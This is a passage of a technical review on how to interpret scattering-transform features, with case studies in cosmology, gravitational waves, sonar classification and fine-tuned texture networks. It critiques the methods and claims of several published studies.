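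Standard scattering features also do not capture the direction of time. Playing a signal backwards reverses its envelopes but leaves their averages unchanged, so a process that builds up slowly and collapses suddenly has the same expected features as its time reversal. Morel and colleagues therefore added correlations that keep some of the phase. The imaginary parts of certain correlations between envelopes are zero for any process that is statistically the same in both directions, so a nonzero value means the process has a direction in time.

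### Sensitive, predictive, meaningful

Applied studies often conflate the claims that a feature is sensitive to a parameter, that it predicts the parameter, and that it can be interpreted as the parameter.

A feature is sensitive to a parameter $\theta$ if its expected value $\mu(\theta)$ changes when $\theta$ changes and everything else stays the same. Averaging thousands of simulations can show this even if nobody could detect the change in a single recording.

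Prediction also depends on how much the feature scatters from one recording to the next. If the scatter is $\sigma$, the uncertainty in the parameter is about $\sigma/|\mu'(\theta)|$. A feature that rises by 2 for each unit of $\theta$ and scatters by 0.1 determines $\theta$ to within about 0.05. With the same sensitivity but a scatter of 10, the uncertainty is 5.

A second unknown parameter makes prediction harder. Small changes in two parameters shift a feature by

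$$\Delta\mu\approx a\,\Delta\theta_1+b\,\Delta\theta_2,$$

which is zero whenever $\Delta\theta_2=-(a/b)\,\Delta\theta_1$. For example, the order-1 feature of a self-similar process at $j=4$ is $2^{4H}\bar S(0)$. It equals 4 both for $H=0.5$ with $\bar S(0)=1$ and for $H=0.25$ with $\bar S(0)=2$. The feature is sensitive to both parameters but determines neither. Adding the feature at $j=8$, which is 16 in the first case and 8 in the second, resolves the ambiguity.

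We can read a feature as a parameter only if we know how the two are related and under what conditions nothing else affects the feature. For self-similar processes analyzed with the stated wavelets, we can read the order-1 slope as $H$.

For fields without such a formula, researchers can look for a pattern instead. *Characterizing Ocean Flows with the Scattering Transform* (2025) condenses the order-2 features of ocean currents into two quantities, "sparsity" and "shape". It illustrates each quantity by generating artificial fields in which that quantity is higher or lower. This links each quantity to a visible property of the field, but not to a physical cause, such as wind strength, that might have produced that property.

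### Matter maps from weak lensing

Cosmologists can observe only one universe, and they treat its distribution of matter as one outcome of a random process. The gravity of matter slightly distorts the images of galaxies behind it, an effect called weak lensing. Astronomers can use these distortions to map the matter along the line of sight.

*A new approach to observational cosmology using the scattering transform* (Cheng, Ting, Ménard and Bruna, 2020) tests scattering features on simulated maps of this kind. The maps differ in $\Omega_m$, the density of matter relative to the critical density, and $\sigma_8$, which measures how unevenly matter is spread. There are 512 maps for each pair of values, each 3.5 degrees on a side.

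They used wavelets at eight scales and four orientations and averaged over the orientations, since the universe has no preferred direction. This left one feature of order 0, eight of order 1 and 28 of order 2. From the sensitivity of these 37 features and their scatter between maps, they calculated how tightly one map would constrain the two parameters. Their figure of merit is 1 divided by the area of the region of likely parameter values, so higher is better. The first three columns of results assume different numbers of visible galaxies per square arcminute, where more galaxies mean less noise:

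| Method | 10 galaxies | 30 galaxies | 100 galaxies | No noise, smoothed map | No noise, full detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, orders 0 to 2 | 50 | 140 | 329 | 1,053 | 3,367 |
| Scattering, orders 1 and 2 | 39 | 91 | 181 | 446 | 1,720 |
| Scattering, orders 0 and 1 | 21 | 55 | 133 | 492 | 565 |
| Power spectrum | 20 | 40 | 67 | 104 | 253 |
| Counts of peaks | 30 | 89 | 162 | 170 | 667 |
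| Trained network | 44 | 121 | 292 | 1,201 | |

Without noise and with full detail, the scattering features do 13 times as well as the power spectrum. Half of this advantage comes from the order-0 feature, the mean of the map, which the power spectrum lacks. According to the study, a fair comparison leaves the mean out, which reduces the factor to about 7. At 30 galaxies the factor is 2.3, and the scattering features without the mean barely beat the counts of peaks, 91 to 89. The mean may also help less in practice, because it is hard to measure in real surveys and neighbouring patches of sky are not independent.

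The trained convolutional network, which comes from another group's earlier work, is compared with the full scattering set because the network had access to the mean. The two perform about equally well, so using fixed wavelets instead of trained filters lost little accuracy. The study attributes the scattering set's small lead in noisy maps to a difference in how the two calculations define the likely region.

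The physical meaning of the features explains where the gain comes from. Order 1 measures how strongly the density of matter varies at each scale, much like a coarse power spectrum. Both mainly determine the combination

$$\Sigma_8=\sigma_8\left(\frac{\Omega_m}{0.3}\right)^{a},\qquad a\approx0.6.$$

Raising $\Omega_m$ from 0.3 to 0.36 increases $\Sigma_8$ by 12 percent, and lowering $\sigma_8$ from 0.8 to 0.717 cancels the increase. Making both changes would hardly affect the order-1 features.

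Order-2 features measure how structures of one size cluster at a larger scale. When the first wavelet is short and the second long, they reflect how haloes, which are dense clumps of matter held together by gravity, cluster. Dividing each order-2 feature by its order-1 parent gives a quantity that, in noiseless maps, responds strongly to changes that leave $\Sigma_8$ the same and hardly at all to changes in $\Sigma_8$. Together, the two orders determine both $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$, but no single feature corresponds to either parameter, because the features describe clustering, which depends on both.

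Cheng, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Cosmological constraints from weak lensing scattering transform using HSC Y1 data*, later moved from simulations to the first year of observations from the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey.

### Squares in place of the modulus

The 2020 study also replaced every modulus by its square, which makes the features mathematically simpler. Order 1 becomes a weighted average of the power spectrum, and order 2 becomes a weighted average of products of four field values, for which cosmologists already have theory. In the noiseless maps with full detail, however, these features had only about a quarter of the constraining power of the standard ones.

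A likely reason is that squares are sensitive to outliers. Suppose the wavelet output is 1 at 100 places in a map and 10 at a single massive clump. The clump contributes 9 percent of the sum of the outputs, 50 percent of the sum of their squares, and 99 percent of the sum of their fourth powers. An order-2 feature with squares grows with the fourth power of the field, so whether a map happens to contain such a clump affects the feature more than the cosmological parameters do. This would explain why the features with squares were worse predictors, even though they are easier to express in formulas.

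### Near-duplicate features in the cosmic microwave background

Matter also bends the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. *Probing Cosmology through Higher-Order CMB Lensing Statistics* (Chen, Hill and Haiman, 2026) simulates maps of this lensing with the noise expected at the Simons Observatory, a telescope project in Chile. The simulations cover 101 combinations of values for $\Omega_m$, the strength $A_s$ of the initial density fluctuations, and the total neutrino mass.

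They too started with 37 scattering features. Removing near-duplicates, with correlations above 0.99, left 22 that were still strongly correlated. The features changed with all three parameters, but adding them to the power spectrum reduced the uncertainty by only 3.9 percent for $\Omega_m$ and 3.5 percent for $A_s$ when the neutrino mass was fixed. Minkowski functionals, which measure the area, boundary length and curvature of the regions above a threshold, reduced these uncertainties by 34 and 32 percent.

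The three authors attribute the weak result to noise, which dominates these maps at most scales and makes the scattering features rise and fall together. The features remained sensitive but lost most of their predictive value.

Removing near-duplicates may also have discarded some information. Suppose one feature is $n+\theta$ and another is $n$, where $n$ is the same random error in both. At any fixed $\theta$ their correlation is 1, yet subtracting the second from the first gives $\theta$ exactly. So a high correlation between two features does not prove that one of them is useless.

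The printed definition of the features omits the modulus between the two wavelets. It also keeps the order-2 features in which the second wavelet is shorter than the first, which most implementations leave out because they add little. Unless this definition is a misprint that the calculation did not follow, noise is not the only possible explanation for the weak result.

### Eccentric orbits in gravitational waves

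Two black holes that orbit each other lose energy by emitting gravitational waves and merge, usually after their orbit has become almost circular. A noticeably elongated, or eccentric, orbit suggests that the pair formed in a dense star cluster or with a third body nearby. Checking every signal for eccentricity with full physical models takes a lot of computing, so *The Shape of Eccentricity* (Canizares, Staelens and Romero-Shaw, 2026) used scattering features to select promising candidates.

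Researchers simulated about 120,000 signals in realistic detector noise and trained a small neural network on the features of each signal's last eight seconds. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the nearly circular orbits as eccentric, the network found 64 percent of the eccentric ones. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it to a probability, found 56 percent. Much of the information was therefore available without a complicated classifier.

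Precession can produce features similar to those from eccentricity. It is a wobble of the orbital plane that occurs when the black holes spin at an angle to their orbit. Both effects make the strength and phase of the wave fluctuate, and order-2 features respond to such fluctuations whatever their cause.

Canizares and colleagues therefore tested the trained network on signals from circular orbits with precession, which it had not seen in training. It flagged at most about 10 percent of them as eccentric, and the rate did not rise noticeably with stronger precession. The features together could evidently distinguish precession from eccentricity, even though a single feature may respond to both. The test included no orbits that were both eccentric and precessing, because the model for eccentric signals did not allow tilted spins.

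The network's score also depends on signal strength, so it is not a measurement of eccentricity. The network seemed to do better with heavier black holes, but these also had stronger signals in the simulated data. Among faint signals, heavier pairs were harder to classify because less of their final approach is visible.

Canizares and colleagues labelled each signal with its eccentricity when the wave's frequency was 10 Hz. Light pairs reach 10 Hz long before the last eight seconds, and their orbits become rounder in the meantime. The network can then receive an almost circular signal labelled as eccentric, so a low score may be correct for those eight seconds and still count as an error.

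## Classifiers for time series and sonar echoes

In many practical problems, signals come with labels instead of parameters such as a frequency or rate. For example, someone records echoes from the seabed, notes which came from an unexploded shell and which from a rock, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. We would like to know which shape in the echo the classifier relies on. Calculations and small examples in this section that name no source are original to this report.

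### What the weights and paths show

Saito and Weber pass scattering features to logistic regression. For each class $k$, it learns a constant $\alpha_k$ and a list of weights $\beta_k$, one per feature, and converts the weighted sums into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha_k+\beta_k\cdot S[x]}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j+\beta_j\cdot S[x]}}.$$

During training, a lasso penalty on the total size of the weights sets most of them to zero. The classifier then uses only the few remaining features, each of which has a known path.

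A feature's path only partly identifies the signal shape that produced it. Weber (2021), in *On Interpreting Sonar Waveforms via the Scattering Transform*, trained such a classifier on simple artificial shapes. For one class, the most negative weight belonged to a feature near the start of the signal, with the first wavelet at 20.7 Hz and the second at 17.4 Hz. At Weber's usual rate of 1,000 samples per second, these are periods of 48 and 57 samples. Early variation on this scale therefore counts against the class, but a step, a hump or a short burst of oscillation could produce it.

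A lasso weight of zero does not show that a feature is uninformative, because if two features always have the same value, the lasso can put the whole weight on either of them.

Linear features are easier to read than scattering features. In *Local discriminant bases*, Saito and Coifman (1994) computed each feature by multiplying the signal by a short waveform and adding up the products, so plotting the waveform shows what the feature responds to. An order-2 scattering feature has no such fixed waveform because computing it involves taking absolute values. Saito and Weber therefore search for the signal that the trained classifier would most readily assign to a given class.

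### Searching for the best input

For class $k$, they look for the signal $x$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{p_k(x)}+\mu\|x\|_1+\nu\|\nabla x\|_2.$$

The first term is 1 when the classifier gives the class a probability of 1, and 100 when that probability is 0.01. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the samples, which favours signals that are zero in most places. The third is the square root of the summed squared differences between neighbouring samples, which favours smooth signals. The numbers $\mu$ and $\nu$ set the strength of the two penalties. According to Saito and Weber, without the penalties the criterion is too rough for the search to converge, and sparse, smooth signals are also easier to interpret.

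The usual way to minimise such a criterion is to compute its gradient, which is how it responds to a small change in each sample, and move downhill. Absolute values make this difficult. Raising $a$ slightly increases the Haar feature $|a-b|$ if $a>b$ and lowers it if $a<b$, so the gradient jumps between $+1$ and $-1$. A wavelet's output crosses zero at many places, and the gradient jumps at each one. Weber found that every gradient step flipped signs at different samples, so the search became a search over combinations of signs. None of the gradient-based or similar methods he tried converged in a reasonable time.

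Sign flips probably don't explain everything, because PDFO, one of the methods that failed for Weber, uses no derivatives. In 2025, Saito and Weber reported preliminary success with PRIMA, software for the same family of methods, which produced similar patterns about ten times faster than the algorithm they had adopted. The added penalties may explain why PRIMA worked when PDFO had not. Gradients can work in other scattering problems. Mitcheltree and colleagues describe the gradients of distances between scattering features as informative, but their networks estimate only a few synthesiser settings, whereas a search for a class pattern can change every sample independently.

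The algorithm that Saito and Weber adopted is differential evolution. It keeps a population of candidate signals and repeats these steps for each candidate $X$:

1. Pick three other candidates at random and form $V=X_1+F\,(X_2-X_3)$, where $F$ is a scaling factor.
2. Build a new candidate by taking some coordinates from $V$ and the rest from $X$.
3. Replace $X$ with the new candidate if the criterion is lower.

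With $X_1=(2,0)$, $X_2=(1,3)$, $X_3=(0,1)$ and $F=0.5$, for example, $V$ is $(2.5,1)$. The algorithm takes large steps while the candidates differ widely and smaller ones as they become more alike. It uses only the value of the criterion, so a jump in the gradient does not matter.

Saito and Weber call this zeroth-order optimisation. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term more narrowly for methods that estimate a gradient from function values, which differential evolution does not do.

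Changing samples one at a time would produce jagged signals, so the search instead adjusts the strengths of cosine waves that add up to the signal. It starts from random signals in which slow waves are stronger than fast ones. In his dissertation, Weber also disturbed the worst fifth of the candidates every four minutes to keep the search from settling on a poor solution.

### Wavelets as derivatives

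Weber first searched for the best input for one feature at a time. With Morlet wavelets, the input found for a typical order-2 feature is a series of bursts. Each burst oscillates at the first wavelet's frequency, and raising the second wavelet's frequency brings the bursts closer together. This agrees with the reading of order 2 as the fluctuation of an envelope.

Saito and Weber instead used the Mexican-hat wavelet, which is real-valued and shaped like the second derivative of a bell curve. Up to a constant factor, filtering with it is the same as smoothing the signal with the bell curve and then taking the second derivative. A wavelet shaped like the first derivative of a bell curve measures slope, the Mexican hat measures curvature, and higher derivatives give more wavelets in the same family.

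Weber used this to work out what the second layer measures. Let $g$ be the output of the first wavelet. If the second wavelet is a first derivative, it gives a smoothed version of $|g|'=\operatorname{sgn}(g)\,g'$, where $\operatorname{sgn}(g)$ is the sign of $g$. If it is a second derivative, it gives a smoothed version of

$$|g|''=\operatorname{sgn}(g)\,g''+2\sum_i|g'(t_i)|\,\delta(t-t_i).$$

Here the $t_i$ are the times at which $g$ crosses zero, and $\delta$ is a spike with area 1. The spikes come from the corners of $|g|$, and the size of each is twice the magnitude of the slope $g'$ at the crossing. For $g=3t$, the slope of $|g|$ jumps from $-3$ to $3$, a change of 6. Weber describes the size as the square of the slope, but one factor of the slope cancels.

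With a Mexican hat in both layers, $g$ is the curvature of the smoothed signal. An order-2 feature then combines the fourth derivative with spikes where the curvature changes sign. The network takes another absolute value and averages the result. Higher-order wavelets in the second layer add more derivatives and quickly make the formula unwieldy.

The formula is still useful for simple shapes. The curvature of a smoothed step changes sign steeply in the middle of the step, which produces a strong spike. A ramp has no curvature along its straight part and only a little at the corner where it begins. For a ramp of 64 samples and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 samples, the first-layer peak at a step of the same height is about eight times as high as the peak at the corner. A Mexican-hat network therefore responds mainly to abrupt edges, whatever the classifier has learned.

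### Cylinders, bells and funnels

The first experiment uses a well-known test set from *Local Discriminant Bases and Their Applications* (Saito and Coifman, 1995). Each signal has 128 samples and contains one event with a height of about 6, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The event is a cylinder, which jumps up, stays level and drops; a bell, which rises in a straight line and then drops; or a funnel, which jumps up and then declines in a straight line.

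Saito and Weber trained on 100 signals per class. They used only the 1,078 order-2 features, which came from 14 wavelets in the first layer, 11 in the second and seven positions in time. The classifier was about 99 percent accurate on 3,000 new signals. The recovered pattern for the bell is active around the abrupt end, the one for the funnel around the abrupt start, and the one for the cylinder around both edges. Saito and Weber interpret these patterns as the essence of each class. None of them shows the ramp that a person would probably mention first when describing a bell or a funnel.

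The position of an edge may matter more to the classifier than its shape. Every event starts between samples 16 and 32 and lasts 32 to 96 samples. A funnel therefore has its sharp edge near the front of the record, a bell has one at sample 48 or later, and a cylinder has one in each region. A classifier with features at seven positions can use these edge positions directly. Even logistic regression on the raw samples reached 94.7 percent in Weber's tests.

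Weber also ran the experiment with each signal shifted by a random amount, moving values that ran off the end to the beginning. His best scattering classifier, which also used Mexican hat wavelets, fell from 99.83 to 71.2 percent accuracy. It still separated cylinders from the other two classes with 96.8 percent accuracy, but only 60.3 percent of its bell and funnel labels were right, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

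Much of this confusion arises because a bell played backwards is a funnel, and averaged scattering features do not show the direction of time. Features at seven positions retain some information about order, but it is of little use in a weighted sum when the event may start anywhere. The recovered patterns for the shifted signals were also unclear, and Weber could not read any of the three directly from the waveform.

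### A class marked by a missing peak

In the second experiment, each signal is a mix of two of three overlapping triangles in random proportions, with added noise. The triangles peak at samples 43, 64 and 85. Class 1 mixes the first and second triangles, class 2 the first and third, and class 3 the second and third. The classifier was 88.9 percent accurate on 3,000 new signals. No classifier could be perfect, because a signal that consists almost entirely of the first triangle could come from class 1 or class 2.

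The patterns for classes 1 and 3 are concentrated around the peaks of their two triangles. The class 2 pattern has no such concentration around the middle peak. Saito and Weber explain that the first and third triangles also occur in the other classes, so the absence of the second is a better sign of class 2. They suggest that it may sometimes help to look for feature "suppressors" as well as feature extractors.

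Weber had noticed something similar in the weights for cylinders, bells and funnels. The weights largest in magnitude were all negative, which means that each class is best described as neither of the other two. Order-2 features cannot fall below zero, so where a weight is negative, the search can only keep the feature small. This naturally leaves gaps in the recovered pattern, which are easy to overlook in a plot.

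After giving the accuracy of 88.9 percent, Saito and Weber write that each recovered pattern gave an "essentially perfect classification rate of 99.99%". They do not explain how they measured this rate. Most likely, the classifier assigned each pattern to its intended class with a probability of 0.9999. The rate cannot be the share of the 3,000 test signals classified correctly, because a single error would give 99.97 percent and no errors would give 100. It also cannot be the share of the three patterns classified correctly.

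If so, the figure shows that the search for a high probability succeeded. It does not support the conclusion that the patterns "essentially discovered the nature of class signal generation mechanism". A suitable test would compare new signals with the three patterns, assign each signal to the best match, and report how often the assignment is correct. That accuracy could be compared with the 88.9 percent.

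### Echo delay and the speed of sound

The sonar work offers a better check because physics predicts what a classifier could use. In *Underwater object classification using scattering transform of sonar signals* (2017), Saito and Weber set out to distinguish unexploded shells on the seabed from other objects. They also simulated echoes from objects of known shape and internal sound speed. In the simulation, a short ping travels through water at 1,503 metres per second to an object about a metre across and at least ten metres away. The model is two-dimensional, treats the object as a uniform fluid and leaves out the seabed.

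Part of the ping bounces off the near side of the object. Another part enters, crosses the object, bounces off the far side and returns. If the object has diameter $D$ and internal speed of sound $c$, the second echo follows the first after

$$\Delta t=\frac{2D}{c}.$$

The 2017 study gives the delay as $D/c$, which counts only one crossing of the object, and Weber's dissertation corrects the formula. For an object 1 metre in diameter, the two crossings take 1 millisecond at 2,000 metres per second and 0.8 milliseconds at 2,500. The delay determines the speed only if the object's size is known, because an object 1.25 metres across also gives a delay of 1 millisecond at 2,500 metres per second.

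The classifiers had to tell these two speeds apart for a triangle, and then tell a triangle from a curved "shark fin" with the same speed. Each score below is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random signal from one class above a random signal from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Fourier magnitudes | Coarser scattering network | Finer scattering network |
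|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of sound | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.99994 |
| Shape | 0.775 | 0.886 | 0.998 |

Fourier magnitudes, which give the strength of each frequency over the whole record, are almost enough to distinguish the speeds, because the delay between two echoes sets the spacing of the frequencies at which they reinforce each other. This spacing is 1,000 Hz for echoes 1 millisecond apart and 1,250 Hz for echoes 0.8 milliseconds apart. The shapes have about the same diameter, so the delay does not distinguish them, and scattering has a much larger advantage over Fourier magnitudes for that task.

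On real echoes from partly buried objects, scattering scored 0.949 and Fourier magnitudes scored 0.819. The evaluation randomly split the data into training and test halves. The description suggests that it split individual echoes rather than objects. If so, both halves contained echoes from the same objects, and the score may not hold for a new shell. The dissertation repeats all these scores but lists different settings for the coarser network and for the one used on real echoes, so it is unclear which wavelets produced them.

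To interpret the simulated cases, Weber searched for signals that maximise the weighted sum of features minus a penalty on the signal's energy. Among the order-1 features, the strongest weight for the slower material lay slightly later in time and at a slightly lower frequency than that for the faster one, as a longer delay would produce. The recovered signal for the slower material contains a pulse, a gap and trailing oscillations, much like a real echo, although the oscillations continue to the end of the record. The signal for the faster material has so much high-frequency content that its waveform is hard to interpret.

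Weber concludes that the classifier uses the delay between echoes. The evidence suggests that it does, but he had derived the delay before he looked for it in the patterns. He does not report the length of the gap in the recovered signal. Comparing it with $2D/c$ would have been a more direct test.

The paths were less helpful. They identify the computation exactly, but in this case they did not lead to a physical description. Some of the largest weights belonged to order-2 features whose second wavelet has a higher frequency than the first, such as 12.3 Hz followed by 31.0 Hz. Envelopes do not normally vary that fast, so the usual reading of order 2 fails for these features. The frequencies are also evidently nominal, since the actual pings were centred near 2,500 Hz.

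The shape classifier is harder to interpret. The recovered signal for the shark fin is positive throughout, dips in the region where most echoes occur, and then has a sharp peak. Weber takes this as some indication that shark-fin echoes are more positive on average and have sharper transitions. He also concludes that the more complicated outline makes the tail of the echo more variable. Unlike the delay, the shape has no simple formula for checking these descriptions, and he calls interpreting scattering features "a somewhat subjective process".

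### What the penalties decide

A recovered pattern depends on the penalties as well as on the classifier. Take a classifier that uses only the Haar feature $|a-b|+|c-d|$, and suppose that it needs a value of 4. All of these signals provide it:

| Signal | Sum of absolute values | Roughness $\lVert\nabla x\rVert_2$ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 8 |
| 0, −2, −2, 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 8 |
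| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 4 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 | 3.46 | 4 |

Saito and Weber's penalties do not distinguish between the first three signals, although one has peaks at its ends and another has a trough in the middle. A penalty on energy would favour the last two. Someone who saw only the selected signal might mistake its shape for a property of the class.

In the 2025 experiments, every pattern has the same score as its upside-down version, because turning a signal upside down doesn't change its order-2 features or the two penalties. The classifier would also give an upside-down funnel the same probability as an upright one, so the plots cannot show that real funnels point upwards.

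The results for the bell show how much the choice of criterion can matter. In 2021, Weber used a penalty on energy and a weighted sum in place of the probability, and obtained a pattern that ramps up from left to right. In 2025, the pattern showed activity only around the abrupt end. The networks also had different settings, so the criterion may not account for the whole difference. Saito and Weber do not give the values of $\mu$ and $\nu$ they used, and they leave choosing them automatically to future work.

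A strong penalty can remove the pattern entirely. Logistic regression also assigns probabilities to a blank signal, based on the constants $\alpha_k$. In Weber's classifier for raw samples, a blank signal had a 94 percent probability of being a bell. This makes $1/p_k$ equal to 1.06, so a pattern could lower the first term by at most 0.06. If the penalties for the pattern add more than that, the blank signal is the best input for the class.

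Repeating the search with different penalties and starting populations would show which parts of a pattern are stable. One could also test the claim about edges on real signals, for example by smoothing the abrupt end of a bell while keeping its ramp and checking whether the probability of the class falls.

Saito and Weber point out that their search should work without a scattering network, on any model that outputs class probabilities, including a trained neural network. Weber cites work from 2009 onwards that looked for inputs that produce a strong response in learned image networks. Wang's *High-Dimensional Gradient-Free Optimization for Neuroscience, Interpretability and LLMs* (2026) describes how evolutionary searches can drive neurons in the visual cortex of primates, even though no one has a formula for these neurons.

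The fixed wavelets also help because one can predict from their formulas, before any search begins, that an inverted signal must get the same score and that Mexican hats respond far more strongly to steps than to ramps. With learned filters, one would have to work out such properties again after each training run.

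## Texture networks whose wavelet filters are then trained

A scattering network with fixed wavelets performs a known calculation, but the wavelets aren't chosen for the task. Training them usually raises accuracy, but it changes the weights that every reading of the features as signal parameters depends on.

Even a small change to a filter can spoil a reading. The signal 11, 12, 14, 18 is an exponential that doubles at every step, plus a constant of 10. The Haar differences within its two pairs are 1 and 4, and the square root of their ratio is the correct growth factor, 2, because the constant cancels. If training changes the weight on the first number of each pair from −1 to −0.9, the outputs become 2.1 and 5.4, and the same formula gives a growth factor of 1.6. This example and the other unsourced examples in this section are original to this reference.

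### An architecture or a particular set of weights

The texture study *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, by Zhang, von Seeger, Lerman and Levie, separates two claims about networks modelled on algorithms. A network has generic algorithmic interpretability if one description fits its architecture whatever its weights are. Some networks, for example, copy the steps of sparse coding, which represents a signal as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary. We can still say that such a network does sparse coding after training, but we can't say what its learned dictionary means. Specific algorithmic interpretability is stronger because it ties the network's trained weights to a known algorithm.

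Both versions of the Haar filter above share a generic interpretation as a weighted sum of two numbers, but only the version with weights −1 and 1 computes a difference. Zhang and colleagues call it an "algorithmic alignment gap" when the architecture matches an algorithm but the trained weights do not. To address this, they start from weights that carry out the algorithm exactly and limit how far training moves them.

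### From scattering transform to trained network

The networks start as a scattering transform, whose features estimate statistics of the random process behind a texture. The transform takes the form of an ordinary convolutional network with filters five pixels wide in four orientations. Each of its four to six blocks filters the image, takes the modulus of the wavelet outputs and keeps every second pixel in each direction. Because the image shrinks from block to block, filters of the same size respond to larger structures in later blocks.

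The standard transform filters each channel separately. A channel is one stream of intermediate values, such as the envelope for one orientation. The trainable network also has filters that add input from neighbouring channels. These filters start at zero, so at first the network computes the scattering transform exactly.

Training has two phases. In the first, only the final linear classifier learns. In the second, the filters learn too, and the training minimises

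$$\sum_n L\big(h_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)+\lambda\,\|\theta_\psi-\theta_{\psi,0}\|_2 .$$

The first term measures how badly the network classifies the training images $x_n$ with labels $y_n$. The second penalizes the distance between the filter weights $\theta_\psi$ and their starting values $\theta_{\psi,0}$. Zhang and colleagues tried penalty strengths of $\lambda=0$, $0.1$ and $1$.

They also give a statistical reason for the penalty by proving a bound on how much worse a network can do on new images than on its training images. The bound's main term is proportional to the distance the weights may move from their starting values, divided by the square root of the number of training images, so doubling the distance requires four times as many images for the same guarantee. The theorem would hold equally for random starting weights that meet its stability condition, so it supports keeping the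 weights close to their starting values but not the claim that the trained weights keep their meaning.

### What fixed filters cost

The experiments used four image collections: the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), with 5,640 photographs in 47 classes; EuroSAT, with satellite images; MINC-2500, with photographs of materials; and SuroTex, a large set of textures. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. ScatNet B.A., by Zarka, Guth and Mallat, is another trainable scattering design.

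| Training data | Fixed scattering | Random start | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Fine-tuned, strongest penalty | ScatNet B.A. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, all | 35.4 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT, 0.5 percent | 27.8 | 45.4 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 43.9 |
| EuroSAT, 10 percent | 78.9 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
| EuroSAT, all | 87.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| MINC-2500, all | 40.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
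| SuroTex, all | 94.6 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 99.5 |

Fine-tuning beat fixed scattering on every dataset, by about 8 points on DTD and when training on a tenth of EuroSAT. Starting from wavelets helped most when training images were scarce. With 0.5 percent of EuroSAT, or eight to nine images per class, the fine-tuned network scored 19 points higher than the same architecture initialized randomly. With all the data, it scored 2.5 points higher.

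Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty for moving away from the scattering transform lowered mean accuracy on all four datasets and at every training-set size. The largest drop was 7 points, on the full MINC-2500. The penalty's target also matters, since a randomly started network with an equally strong pull towards zero scored only 2.5 percent on DTD, where guessing gives 2.1.

ScatNet B.A. keeps its wavelets fixed and learns how to combine channels. It had the highest accuracy by a clear margin on MINC-2500, the least texture-like of the four datasets, and by a narrow margin on SuroTex. On DTD it had the lowest accuracy, although it classified nearly all of its training images correctly. The MINC-2500 result shows that fixed wavelets need not limit a network's accuracy, though ScatNet B.A. also had nearly four times as many parameters as the competing network on that dataset.

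Research on ordinary image networks supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) froze the spatial filters of ResNets, a common type of image network, at their random starting values and trained only the mixing of channels. These networks were almost as accurate as fully trained ones. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced the learned spatial filters of a ConvNeXt network with eight filters built from smoothed bell curves and their derivatives. The network classified ordinary photographs almost as well as with filters trained from scratch.

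Whether fixed filters reduce accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. In *Parametric Scattering Networks*, Gauthier, Thérien and colleagues (2021) put fixed scattering in front of a trained network and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With all 50,000 training images, the combination scored 92.3 percent and a fully trained network scored 96.8 percent. With 100 images, the combination scored 43.2 percent and the fully trained network scored 38.8 percent.

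Gauthier and colleagues also trained filters while keeping each one a Morlet wavelet, adjusting only its width, orientation, frequency and aspect ratio. These four parameters therefore still describe each filter after training. With a linear classifier on the full CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 65.6 to 69.6 percent, while training every pixel of the filters freely lowered it to 64.5 percent. On a texture dataset, the adjustable wavelets became less selective for orientation, but accuracy did not improve.

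### Making textures from the starting features

Before training any filters, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the scattering features contain what makes a texture recognisable. They started from random noise and changed its pixels until its averaged features matched those of a photograph. For colour images, they also matched the correlations between the colour channels. Finally, they adjusted each channel's intensities to match their distribution in the photograph. The resulting images resembled the photographs. Because each image began as independent noise, its layout could not have been copied from the photograph.

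They judged the images by eye and took the method from *Multiscale Sparse Microcanonical Models* (Bruna and Mallat, 2018), which had made a more informative comparison. Some of that paper's images matched a texture only in the average size of its wavelet outputs, which order 1 measures. Images that matched the full set of scattering features had a geometry much closer to the original, so order 2 evidently contributes to what a viewer recognises. *Generalized Rectifier Wavelet Covariance Models For Texture Synthesis* (Brochard, Sixin Zhang and Mallat, 2022) added a numerical score based on the features of VGG, a trained image network.

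Such a test assesses all the features together. If a synthetic image shows a brick wall, we know that the features jointly capture bricks, but not whether any one of them measures the width of a brick. One could check this by raising a single feature while holding the others fixed and seeing what changes in the image. The test also used only the network before training, so it gives no evidence about the trained features.

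### Three checks on the trained filters

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the fine-tuned filters were still wavelets by measuring each filter's response to a constant image, which is zero if the filter's weights add up to zero. The altered Haar filter from the start of this section fails this check, since −0.9 and 1 add up to 0.1. The randomly initialized networks clearly failed. In the fine-tuned networks, the typical filter had a much smaller response, which shrank further with stronger penalties. The worst filter did worse as the training set grew, although the penalty limited this effect. Many filters that are not wavelets also have weights that add up to zero, so the check can only "rule a filter out as a wavelet, not certify it as one".

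The second check looks for the Morlet wavelet that best matches a trained filter $w$. If $\psi_{\text{fit}}$ is that wavelet, the mismatch is

$$\rho=\frac{\|w-\psi_{\text{fit}}\|}{\|w\|}.$$

With $\rho=0.1$, for example, the difference between the two has 1 percent of the filter's energy. Filters that changed less during training were closer to a Morlet wavelet.

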